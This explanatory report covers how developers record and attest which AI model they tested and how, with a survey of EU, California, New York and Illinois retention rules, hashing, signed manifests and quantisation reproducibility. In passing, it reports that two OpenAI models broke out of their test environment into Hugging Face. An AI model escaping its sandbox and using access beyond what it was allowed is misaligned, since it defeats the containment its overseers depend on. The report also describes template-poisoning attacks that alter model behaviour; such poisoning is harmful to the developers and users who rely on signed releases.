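# Record-keeping and attestation showing which AI model was tested and how

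## What the records must show, and the basic terms

Record-keeping for AI model tests means keeping enough evidence for people who were not there to work out later which model the testers examined, what they did with it and what happened. Attestation means that a person, or in some cases a chip, signs a statement about those facts. Both matter most for the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own products, and California and the European Union now require them to report on the results. The records a company keeps determine whether anyone can check its report a year later.

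### Dangerous-capability tests and their summaries

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could cause serious harm on its own or help a person cause it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) shows the scale of harm lawmakers have in mind. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight.

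Testers cannot stage such an event, so they measure something smaller and draw conclusions from it. In biology, they often use exam questions about laboratory procedures, and experts or a second model grade the answers. In hacking, they usually use a capture-the-flag task, in which the model types commands on a computer set up with a known weakness and passes if it finds a short string of text hidden there. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, uses 95 of these tasks, covering web exploitation, cryptography and related skills. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

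Companies act on such findings. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that this means Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections in response.

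Regulators seldom watch developers test their models. In Europe the main instrument is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for complying with the EU's AI Act. Signing is optional, and developers may show compliance in other ways (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A developer that signs writes its own Model Report and gives it to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. The report must include the relevant results, an account of how the developer ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. California requires only that large developers publish summaries of their assessments and the results.

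There are decent reasons for working from summaries. The full output of a large test can be far more than an official could read, and parts of it are trade secrets or dangerous in themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), advises developers to leave hazardous details out of public reports and show them to an independent body instead.

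As a result, readers must take a great deal on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, says that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or lets a reader see whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results, the outsiders' reports contained 16.6% of those settings and the developers' reports contained none. The results cover all sorts of benchmarks, most of them unrelated to weapons or hacking, and companies may well have the missing settings on file. The count is evidence of poor publication, which is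 a lesser fault than poor record-keeping, but an outsider cannot tell the two apart.

### The model and the test

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs 400 hacking tasks, three times each, on a model that it is still training, and the model succeeds in 20% of the 1,200 attempts. Five weeks later, the developer releases a further-trained version to the public. Here, checkpoint A is the version it tested and checkpoint B is the version it released.

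*Weights* are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. When a company publishes an "open-weight" model, people can download its weights as very large files. The weights keep changing during training, and engineers save copies along the way, each of which is called a *checkpoint*. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good practice with a fictional model, Apex 2.7, whose developer tested both a near-final checkpoint and the final one and labelled each with a timestamp down to the second. Product names are much less exact. Reuel and colleagues note that one model may appear in different places as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

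A model's *configuration* is everything besides its weights that affects how it behaves in use: the system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's first message), the tools it can call, the settings that control randomness in its answers, the numerical precision of the calculation, the filters around it and the software that serves it. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Attributing Fable 5's hacking score to Mythos 5 would be a serious mistake, even though the underlying model is the same. The *tested model* and the *deployed model* (the one the developer serves to users) are therefore each defined by a checkpoint together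 with a configuration.

An *evaluation run* is one execution of a test suite on one model in one configuration. In the invented case, a run consists of three attempts at each of the 400 tasks by checkpoint A. Each attempt produces a *transcript*, the full record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls and score. A transcript might show the model scanning a server, trying a password that fails, then finding an outdated program and breaking in through it. The *evaluation log* is the file that holds all 1,200 transcripts, along with the settings, errors and scores.

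On its own, a language model only produces text, so a hacking test needs a *scaffold*, software that lets the model use tools and work in steps. A simple scaffold takes each command the model writes, runs it on a practice machine and returns the result to the model. The choice of scaffold is part of *elicitation*, the work of bringing out a model's full ability during a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that careful prompts and access to tools can both raise a model's performance after training. If a scaffold stops every attempt after 20 commands, and the success rate rises when testers raise the limit to 200, the earlier score partly reflected the limit. Developers have little commercial reason to work hard to get an alarming score, which is presumably why the European chapter requires testers to at least match the elicitation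 skill of the people likely to misuse the model.

In cryptography, a *hash* is a short fingerprint that a standard calculation produces from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. The same calculation works on an enormous file of weights, and changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. A developer that gives a regulator the hash of checkpoint A cannot later pass off another file as checkpoint A, and the regulator never has to hold the weights. However, somebody must recompute the hash from the real file, and a hash cannot show whether a transcript is honest or invented.

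A *digital signature* ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer combines the file's hash with a secret number, the private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result. If the head of testing signs a log reporting a 20% success rate and a colleague later changes the figure to 12%, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed this exact file, but the log could still have been wrong when it was signed.

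### Two meanings of attestation

Lawyers and auditors use "attestation" for something a person or organisation does. *Attestation*, an entry in a lexicon from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as an assertion, following a review, that something has met specified requirements. Electropedia's *attestation* (2013), from a dictionary of electrical terms, has nearly the same definition and adds that such an assurance does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. The most important form here is the *officer statement*, in which a named, responsible person at the developer signs to confirm that stated facts about the testing are true. McCaslin and colleagues also use the word for a statement made by people, but those people belong to an outside body that has seen details too hazardous to publish.

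Computer engineers mean something quite different. In *hardware attestation* a key inside a chip signs a message about which software is running on it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *RFC 9334*, an internet standards body's description of the general design, break the process into stages:

1. The device measures its own software. In a layered design each piece measures the next before starting it, so the built-in startup code checks the program that loads the operating system, and that program checks the operating system.
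2. The device signs these measurements and sends them to a verifier.
3. The verifier appraises them, for instance by comparing them with the values it expects from approved software.
4. Whoever relies on the device acts on the verdict. A bank's computer might refuse to do business with a machine that fails.

In principle, an AI server could use the same method to show that it had loaded a file of weights with a particular hash. The European chapter already uses the word in this sense, listing "attested" secure hardware among the ways to protect unreleased weights. That measure is meant to prevent theft, so a developer could comply in full and still have no chip-signed evidence about its tests.

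Neither kind of attestation can replace the other. An officer can lie, or can sign in good faith for a test that someone else ran badly. If the hardware is sound, a chip's message leaves less room for that sort of error about what ran, but it covers only what the device measured. It could show that checkpoint A was running, but not whether the 400 tasks were any good.

### Five questions about one number

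Suppose now that the invented developer keeps nothing from its test except the figure of 20%. An official who wants to rely on that figure needs answers to five questions:

1. Which model did the developer test?
2. How did it test the model?
3. Is the record complete and unaltered?
4. Is the deployed model the same as the tested one?
5. Who answers for the statement?

A reader cannot answer any of these questions from the figure alone. It does not identify checkpoint A, so the developer could have tested an early copy, or one with its safeguards switched on. The safeguards matter because a model that refuses a hacking task fails it, and the total does not show whether a model failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability. McCaslin and colleagues count it as selective disclosure when a developer reports only the results of a safeguarded model, since the model then appears less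 dangerous than it would be once someone found a way around the safeguards.

The score also doesn't show how the test was run. A broken tool might have spoiled a quarter of the tasks, or the scaffold might have cut off attempts that were close to succeeding. Even "20%" is ambiguous, because solving 80 tasks on all three attempts gives the same total as solving 240 tasks on one attempt in three. Differences in method are probably one reason published scores often disagree. Reuel and colleagues found that when several organisations had reported the same measurement, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

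The developer may also have run the 400 tasks four times with different scaffolds and reported only the lowest score, or dropped some awkward tasks after seeing the results. Companies have sometimes tried several variants of a model to do well on ordinary benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues expect that similar worries could arise over safety tests. Developers can also change a record for innocent reasons. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) added a note to the GPT-6 Astra system card, its published safety report on the model, explaining that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and put results from the new versions in an appendix. Readers know about that change because OpenAI logged it, whereas a percentage alone would not show which version of the test it came from.

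Checkpoint B is the most obvious gap. Users never use checkpoint A, and five weeks of further training can change what a model is able to do. McCaslin and colleagues warn that earlier checkpoints are often less capable than the final one, so their test results tend to understate what the final model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly says that an audit conclusion about a whole system can become misleading within days or weeks. Checkpoint B might be no better at hacking than checkpoint A, but an official can't tell from A's 20% score.

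Finally, if a figure has no name attached, investigators have nobody to question about it. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A dispute over the 20% could therefore depend on what the people responsible for it knew at the time, such as whether they knew of other runs or knew that checkpoint B was already in training. With the transcripts and the log gone, an investigator would have little evidence except those people's memories.

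## Which records the law requires, and for how long

The invented developer can largely decide whether its transcripts still exist a year after the test. Rules in the EU, California, New York and Illinois require companies to keep descriptions of their tests, files on serious incidents, audit reports and the unredacted originals of published documents. None of the retention clauses mentions evaluation logs, weights or hashes. The European code of practice comes closest, because the regulator can later ask for more transcripts. New York had a stronger rule on paper until lawmakers rewrote its statute in March 2026.

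### The EU's AI Act

The code is optional, but Article 53 of the AI Act requires a provider (a company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market) to draw up technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the testing process and results, and Annex XI sets its minimum contents. For models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones, the minimum includes a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, and of any adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them and to document serious incidents.

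An official could therefore demand an account of the 400 hacking tasks and of how the developer arrived at 20%. But the Act requires only a description, so on a plain reading, a provider could describe the test thoroughly, delete the 1,200 transcripts and still comply.

Article 53 of the Act does not specify how long a provider must keep its records. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who must keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. A European provider, such as the French company Mistral, needs no representative, so the ten-year rule does not apply to it.

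Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation, plus any further information it needs to check compliance. That power is broad enough to cover logs and hashes, but the Commission can obtain them only if the developer has kept them.

These duties began on August 2, 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 for newer models and will begin in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) explains. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,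 a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Those fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission had questioned leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She did not name the companies.

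The Commission has also adopted procedural rules, which took effect on August 10. They cover how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and time limits for proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft let the Commission demand access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. PPC Land said the draft added no new substantive obligations, so it probably did not change what a provider has to keep. An inspector with access to the weights would see only what the company still had, so if checkpoint A was gone, the inspector would be examining checkpoint B.

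### What signatories of the European code must keep

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is much more specific. Its safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted, consists of numbered commitments and measures. The record contents and retention periods below do not bind companies that have not signed the code.

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to include all relevant results and explain how the developer ran and scored its tests. The report must also describe the tasks, how the developer elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across model versions and evaluation settings. If the hypothetical developer tried four scaffolds, this comparison seems to require all four scores, at least if the developer accepts that the extra runs were relevant.

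The same measure requires "at least five, random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation". These can include trajectories, which are in effect step-by-step transcripts of what a model did. The stated purpose is to help outsiders interpret the results independently. A developer must also include any trajectory that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and must provide a "sufficiently large number" of further random samples if the AI Office later asks.

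The measure does not define what counts as one evaluation. If the whole hacking suite counts as one, five transcripts out of 1,200 is about 0.4%, too few to reveal much about the rest. The measure also does not specify who draws the samples or how anyone would confirm that the draw was random, and it sets no deadline for the AI Office to ask for more.

Among current rules, the duty to supply more samples comes closest to requiring developers to keep transcripts. A developer that had saved only the original five samples could not comply with a later request for more. A cautious company would therefore keep the full set, but it would have to infer that duty, and the measure contains no guidance on how long the duty lasts.

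Measure 7.7 requires developers to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the report up to 15 business days late, provided it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must justify the decision to proceed and describe material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the test results or the samples. A model could therefore be on the market for about three weeks before the AI Office sees the evidence from its tests.

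Each new version of the Model Report needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why, and the company must give the AI Office access to it within five business days. The chapter requires companies to update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities and behaviour have not changed.

Measure 10.1 sets the longest retention period. Signatories must draw up detailed descriptions of the evaluations, "including their results and strategies", and of the model's architecture, its integration into larger systems and its safety mitigations. They must keep this documentation up to date, retain it for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide it to the AI Office on request. A table of scores would seem to be enough for the "results", because the measure requires a description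 of the evaluations, although the word could be read to include every transcript. Unlike the rule for Model Reports, Measure 10.1 does not mention a changelog, so it is unclear whether signatories must save superseded versions.

Signatories must also keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessment, such as a decision to release checkpoint B based on tests of checkpoint A. The ten-year clause appears before this duty in the text and may not apply to it. Signatories do not have to store the material in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks. This saves work, but an account assembled after such a request is weaker evidence than a note written on the day of the decision.

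Measure 9.4 requires developers to keep relevant information about incidents for at least five years from the date of the documentation or of the incident, whichever is later. This is half the period for evaluation descriptions, but the required contents are closer to raw evidence. Incident records must identify the model involved, the chain of events, the outputs that contributed to the harm and the inputs that produced them.

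Samwald and colleagues give a good reason for starting these files early. Information that could explain a serious incident is often scattered, and it may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of the incident. Tests can themselves cause such incidents. 高 recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Someone investigating such a case would want the test transcript, and a description written for a Model Report would be a poor substitute.

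The chapter even provides for the destruction of weights, since its security commitment lasts only until a developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. A signatory could delete checkpoint A the day after the test and keep for ten years a description of how A performed, but nobody could repeat the test on the same model.

### How New York lost its test-record clause

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have gone further under an amended Senate version of the bill, S6953-A. That version would have required large developers to record information on the specific tests and results in any assessment of a model, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. Developers would have had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years.

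Governor Kathy Hochul signed a later version of the bill in December 2025, and summaries of the signed act still include a duty to keep testing records. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, developers had to keep testing procedures and results in enough detail to support regulatory review and independent audit. The trade publication PYMNTS also listed detailed testing records among the obligations.

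Even the early print required developers to record the information only "as and when reasonably possible". The records had to be enough for an outsider to replicate the *procedure*, which means running the same 400 tasks in the same way, and someone could do that on a different model. The clause did not clearly require developers to keep the original transcripts or a saved copy of the tested checkpoint. But a developer would still have had to record the scaffold, the number of attempts and the scoring rule, not just the 20% result.

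When Hochul signed the bill, she attached a memorandum objecting that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She also announced an agreement with the legislature to clarify it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The quoted objection applies fairly well to test records, though it does not single them out. The clause left open which third parties a developer should have in mind and how much access to the model they would have.

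Hochul signed the promised changes into law on March 27, 2026, as chapter 96 (S8828), according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole earlier article and replaces it with one that closely follows California's law. The replacement contains neither the earlier test-record duty nor the annual independent audit from S6953-A.

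The article's only retention rule now concerns redactions. A developer may black out parts of a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must then describe and justify the redaction, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The article does not specify when the five years begin.

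This is a narrow duty that applies only when a company redacts something. Leaving a fact out of a summary is not redaction, so a developer that publishes "20% on our hacking suite" without ever drafting a longer version has no unredacted original to keep. The 1,200 transcripts almost certainly fall outside the rule.

The article also does not give any official an express right to demand the unredacted information. Large developers must name a contact person to receive inquiries, but the attorney general would presumably have to get the material through an investigation or a lawsuit. The violations that carry penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat offences, do not include failure to retain the information. The attorney general might argue that a redacted report does not comply with the law once the original is gone, but the text does not settle this.

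The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state has already opened registration for large developers, and in November Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the law and may consider extra reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps demand fuller accounts of tests. A rule ordering companies to archive their logs would be easier to challenge, since the grant of power mentions reporting and publication but not retention.

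### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains the redaction rule that New York later copied, including the five-year period. It has no separate duty to keep test records, so developers can mostly decide what to do with the files behind their published summaries.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, repeats the five-year redaction rule. It adds a requirement that developers publish the summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Software could then collect and compare the results of many models, which would help people spot a figure that changes between reports but not check one that was wrong from the start.

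The more important addition is an annual independent audit. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an outside auditor to check its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks and reports. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency receive a redacted copy of the audit report, and the company must keep an unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". Because the audit covers the company's compliance as a whole, it is somewhat unclear which model's withdrawal starts the five years.

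The audit report has to describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. An investigator in 2032 could therefore learn what sort of records existed in 2028, even if the developer had since deleted them. The auditor may not have copies, because the developer can forbid auditors to copy, keep or remove material. In that case, the developer would have the only archive.

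Suppose the invented developer releases its model in March 2027 and withdraws it in March 2031. The European code would require it to keep the evaluation descriptions until at least March 2037. New York's abandoned clause would have required it to keep the test records until March 2036. Under the redaction rules in the three states, the duty would end around March 2032, if the period starts when the company publishes its report. New York's period of deployment plus five years would have outlasted the European one only for models in service for more than five years.

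All three states also penalise large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. The laws do not require a large developer to promise to keep every evaluation log for six years, but one that made this promise in its framework could be penalised for breaking it. It could later change the framework, though it would have to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days.

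### Other commitments and proposals

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Officials who watched a test would depend less on the developer's files, but their successors would still need a record of it.

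Voluntary deadlines will arrive sooner. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September. The standards would be a natural place for rules on test records.

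South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to prepare and keep documents showing what they did to make those systems safe and reliable. High-impact systems are those for sensitive uses such as health care and hiring. Because the duty depends on what a system is used for, it would not obviously cover a hacking test on a general-purpose model.

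### Should the law name logs, weights and hashes?

Lawmakers have reasonable grounds for keeping documentation requirements general. Samwald and colleagues state that the detail in documentation should be proportionate to the risk, and they let smaller companies write shorter Model Reports. They also describe evaluating and securing these models as an evolving challenge. If a statute fixed a log format in 2026, companies might have to maintain useless files by 2029, while a duty to describe the test would still make sense.

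Security is a more serious worry, because some transcripts are hazardous in themselves and old weights are a target for thieves. The European code requires a developer to protect old weights for as long as it keeps them, unless it has published them or the code's exemption for weaker models applies. It may be safest to delete an early checkpoint that has no safeguards.

Cost is a weaker objection to keeping these records than it seems, because storage is cheap. If each of the 1,200 transcripts ran to 50,000 words, the set would come to 60 million words. That would take about two years to read full-time, but as plain text it would take up roughly 360 megabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Even a hypothetical model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, would fit on a single two-terabyte hard drive. The main expense would be guarding the files, controlling access to them and answering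 lawyers who want to see them. Companies may also dislike the duty because they fear a complete archive would help someone sue them, which is understandable, but the public has little reason to oppose it on those grounds.

The party under scrutiny writes the description, which weakens these requirements. If the hypothetical developer misread its results or left out the run that went badly, a ten-year retention rule will preserve that mistake. Samwald and colleagues accept that nobody can reliably reconstruct the facts of an incident afterwards. The same reasoning applies to a test, where a transcript may show that a tool was broken or that the model refused to take part.

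The objections are also stronger for some records than for others. They are strong for weights, at least for checkpoints that would be dangerous if stolen. For transcripts, they support secure storage and limited access more than deletion. They barely apply to hashes, which are tiny and reveal nothing useful about how to build the model. A regulator could keep a hash of checkpoint A for a decade at almost no cost, and lawmakers could leave the choice of method to guidance that officials update. It is hard to see a good reason for the law not to require at least a hash.

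The table sets out the main duties as they stand in December 2026, along with the clause that New York abandoned.

| Instrument | What the developer must keep or provide | For how long | Who can demand or receive it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55, Annex XI | Technical documentation, including descriptions of evaluations and their results | No period for the provider; ten years after market placement for a non-EU provider's representative | AI Office, on request | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2026, or August 2027 for older models |
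| EU code, Measures 7.3 and 7.7 (voluntary) | Model Report with relevant results, methods and at least five random samples per evaluation; more samples on request | No period | AI Office, by market placement, with a possible delay of 15 business days | On signing |
| EU code, Measure 10.1 (voluntary) | Detailed descriptions of evaluations, results and mitigations; a record of key decisions | Ten years after market placement; unclear for key decisions | AI Office, on request | On signing |
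| EU code, Measure 9.4 (voluntary) | Information on serious incidents | Five years from the documentation or the incident, whichever is later | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | On signing |
| New York, S6953-A | Test information detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure | Deployment plus five years | Outside auditor | Absent from the final law |
| New York, final RAISE Act | Unredacted originals of redacted information | Five years | No express right of access | January 1, 2027 |
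| California, SB 53 | Unredacted originals of redacted information | Five years | No express right of access | January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | Unredacted originals of redacted information | Five years | Outside auditor | January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | Unredacted audit report | Deployment plus five years | Attorney general and emergency management agency, in redacted form | January 1, 2028 |

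## Fixing the identity of the tested model

A regulator who wants to keep a hash of checkpoint A must first decide what checkpoint A includes. A large model is stored as a folder of files, and the 20% score also depended on a system prompt, a set of tools and a lot of software. Engineers record these in a *manifest*, a signed list of the hashes of every file involved and the settings that affected the result.

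### Why a name does not identify a model

A company that runs its model as an online service can replace the weights without changing the name customers use, so one name can cover many sets of weights. A single underlying model can also have more than one name, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The European Commission (2025) uses the word "model" even more broadly in its guidelines on the AI Act. It treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run, including changes after release, as part of the life of the same model. It does so because developers compress models, merge them and train one to imitate another, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. On this reading, which is not binding, checkpoints A and B are the same model, so the invented developer could truthfully state that it had tested "the model" without testing the version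 it released.

In the glossary that Samwald and colleagues wrote for the European code, one "model" may have many versions, fine-tuned for different purposes or equipped with different tools or safeguards. In risk assessment, the word generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version in wide use. Where the code compares models, the word refers to single versions.

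The broad definition stops a company from shedding its duties by calling each update a new model, but it doesn't identify which version was tested. Copies altered by other companies are harder to track. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuned copies therefore have new weights but no documentation duty.

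The code's one place for a hash is in the transparency chapter's documentation form, which has a field for evidence of the model's authenticity, "where available". The form's examples are a secure hash if the developer distributes the files, or a web address if it runs the model as a service. Signatories must keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model goes on the market, which would preserve any hash entered there. A web address shows only where to send requests, and the developer can change the model behind it at any time. Companies usually offer their most capable closed models as services, so the form allows this weaker evidence for some of the models that matter most.

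### Building the manifest

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) sets out a method that would work for checkpoint A with small additions:

1. Hash each weight file. With a trillion weights, checkpoint A would take up 2 terabytes, perhaps as 200 files of 10 gigabytes. With separate hashes, many processors can share the work, and a checker can later examine one file without reading the rest.
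2. List the file names and hashes in a fixed order and layout. The same list in a different order would produce a different hash.
3. Add the configuration, either as plain text or as further files with their own hashes.
4. Compute one *root hash* from the whole list. This single string then identifies everything on the list and is short enough to print in a Model Report.
5. Sign the result.

A manifest for checkpoint A might look like this, with invented hashes cut to eight characters:

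```
MANIFEST A-2            checkpoint A, filters off
Created                 2027-02-08 09:14:31 UTC
Related                 A-1 (same weights, filters on)

WEIGHTS                 200 files, 16 bits per weight
  weights-001           sha256  7be1c04f...
  weights-002           sha256  e90a5d27...
  (198 more)
  add-on weights        none

CONFIGURATION
  tokenizer             sha256  41c8f3b2...
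  chat template         sha256  b06d19ea...
  system prompt         sha256  0fa2773c...
  tools                 command line, file editor; no internet
  sampling              temperature 1.0; 8,000 tokens per reply
  precision in use      16 bits, no conversion
  input/output filters  off
  serving software      version 4.2.1, sha256 c35e9a60...

ROOT HASH               sha256  9d17b8e4...
SIGNED BY               head of testing, key 5F21
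```

The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the small units that the model processes. The chat template arranges the user's message in the layout the model expects. The developer must keep the tokenizer and chat template files and the system prompt, along with their hashes, because nobody can recover the text from a hash. Details of the test, such as the task list and the number of attempts, belong in the evaluation log, which should include the root hash.

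To check a manifest, someone verifies its signature, recomputes every hash from the files on disk and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. The check fails if any hash differs. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible, because a malicious insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It also recommends checking as late as possible, ideally just before the software loads the model into memory. For the hacking test, the testing software could run this check at the start and write the root hash into the log.

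*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary processors are too slow to sign and check very large models at every stage of their life. Hashing on them is still fast enough for a one-off safety test, which could itself easily take days. At one gigabyte a second, a single processor core would hash 2 terabytes in about 33 minutes, and many cores working on separate files would need far less time if the storage could supply the data fast enough.

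A manifest has a major weakness because the developer decides which files to list. The developer could sign an accurate manifest for checkpoint A and then run the 400 tasks on a weaker model. Ruling that out requires evidence of what the computer loaded.

### What changes behaviour besides the weights

Leaving a setting out of the manifest can make a score impossible to interpret even when every weight hash matches.

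| Setting | How it affects the model | What goes wrong if the manifest omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Operators often round weights to fewer bits to save memory, which can cost some ability | Nobody can tell whether a low score reflects the model or the rounding |
| System prompt and chat template | These shape every reply, including what the model refuses | An instruction to avoid security work could pull the score down and leave no trace |
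| Tools | With a command line, the model can attack the practice server; without one, it can only describe an attack | A score from a model without tools could pass for a measure of full ability |
| Sampling settings | These control the randomness and length of replies | A later tester gets a different score and cannot explain the gap |
| Add-on weights | A small, separately trained file alters the model when the software loads it | All 200 weight hashes match, but the model behaves differently |
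| Input and output filters | Separate software blocks some requests and answers | Blocked attempts look like failures, so the model seems less capable |
| Serving software | It prepares the text, runs the calculation and returns the reply | An update or a bug changes the answers although no model file has changed |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined an attack through the templates and auxiliary files around a model. Many developers sign only the weights or the packaged program, so anyone who can edit a template afterwards can change how the model behaves without invalidating the signature. Signing the complete release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack. Developers on open sharing sites rarely do this because they treat templates as code they expect to keep editing.

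A developer may change its system prompt every week, and each change needs a new manifest. To limit the work, the developer can reuse the hashes of unchanged weight files and rehash only the small files.

### Precision and the trouble with converted files

Precision deserves more attention than the other settings because changing it usually creates a new file. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studies models that people download and run on their own computers. They typically run a compressed copy, often with about 4 bits per weight and usually made by someone other than the original developer. A signature on the original weights does not cover the copy.

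Repeating a conversion and comparing hashes can show a mismatch even when the original file is the same, because the output can depend on the computer. Liu and Tsai converted one file on an Apple machine and on a Linux machine with a different type of processor, and the results differed in three of the four formats they tried. The conversion program searches for the best scaling factor for each small block of weights. On one machine, the program fused a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds slightly differently. When two candidate factors were nearly tied, this difference in rounding changed which one the program chose, and therefore changed the stored weights.

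One compiler setting made all four formats match, with almost no effect on quality. On a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, the two versions of one converted model scored 10.750 and 10.744, a difference within the noise.

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but different hashes are weak evidence that two models behave differently. A dishonest party caught with an altered file can therefore blame the compiler. Liu and Tsai's statistical test detected scattered random tampering once there was enough of it, but missed a targeted edit. They concluded that a checker should require an exact match, which is possible only if the person who made the file recorded how they made it.

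Among 198 popular collections of converted models, Liu and Tsai found none that recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, the processor type and related settings. Only 19 named the release of the conversion software. But the missing information is small. For four collections that had published their inputs, Liu and Tsai added two undisclosed details (the compiler setting and a list of which precision to use for each part of the model) and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on a Linux machine.

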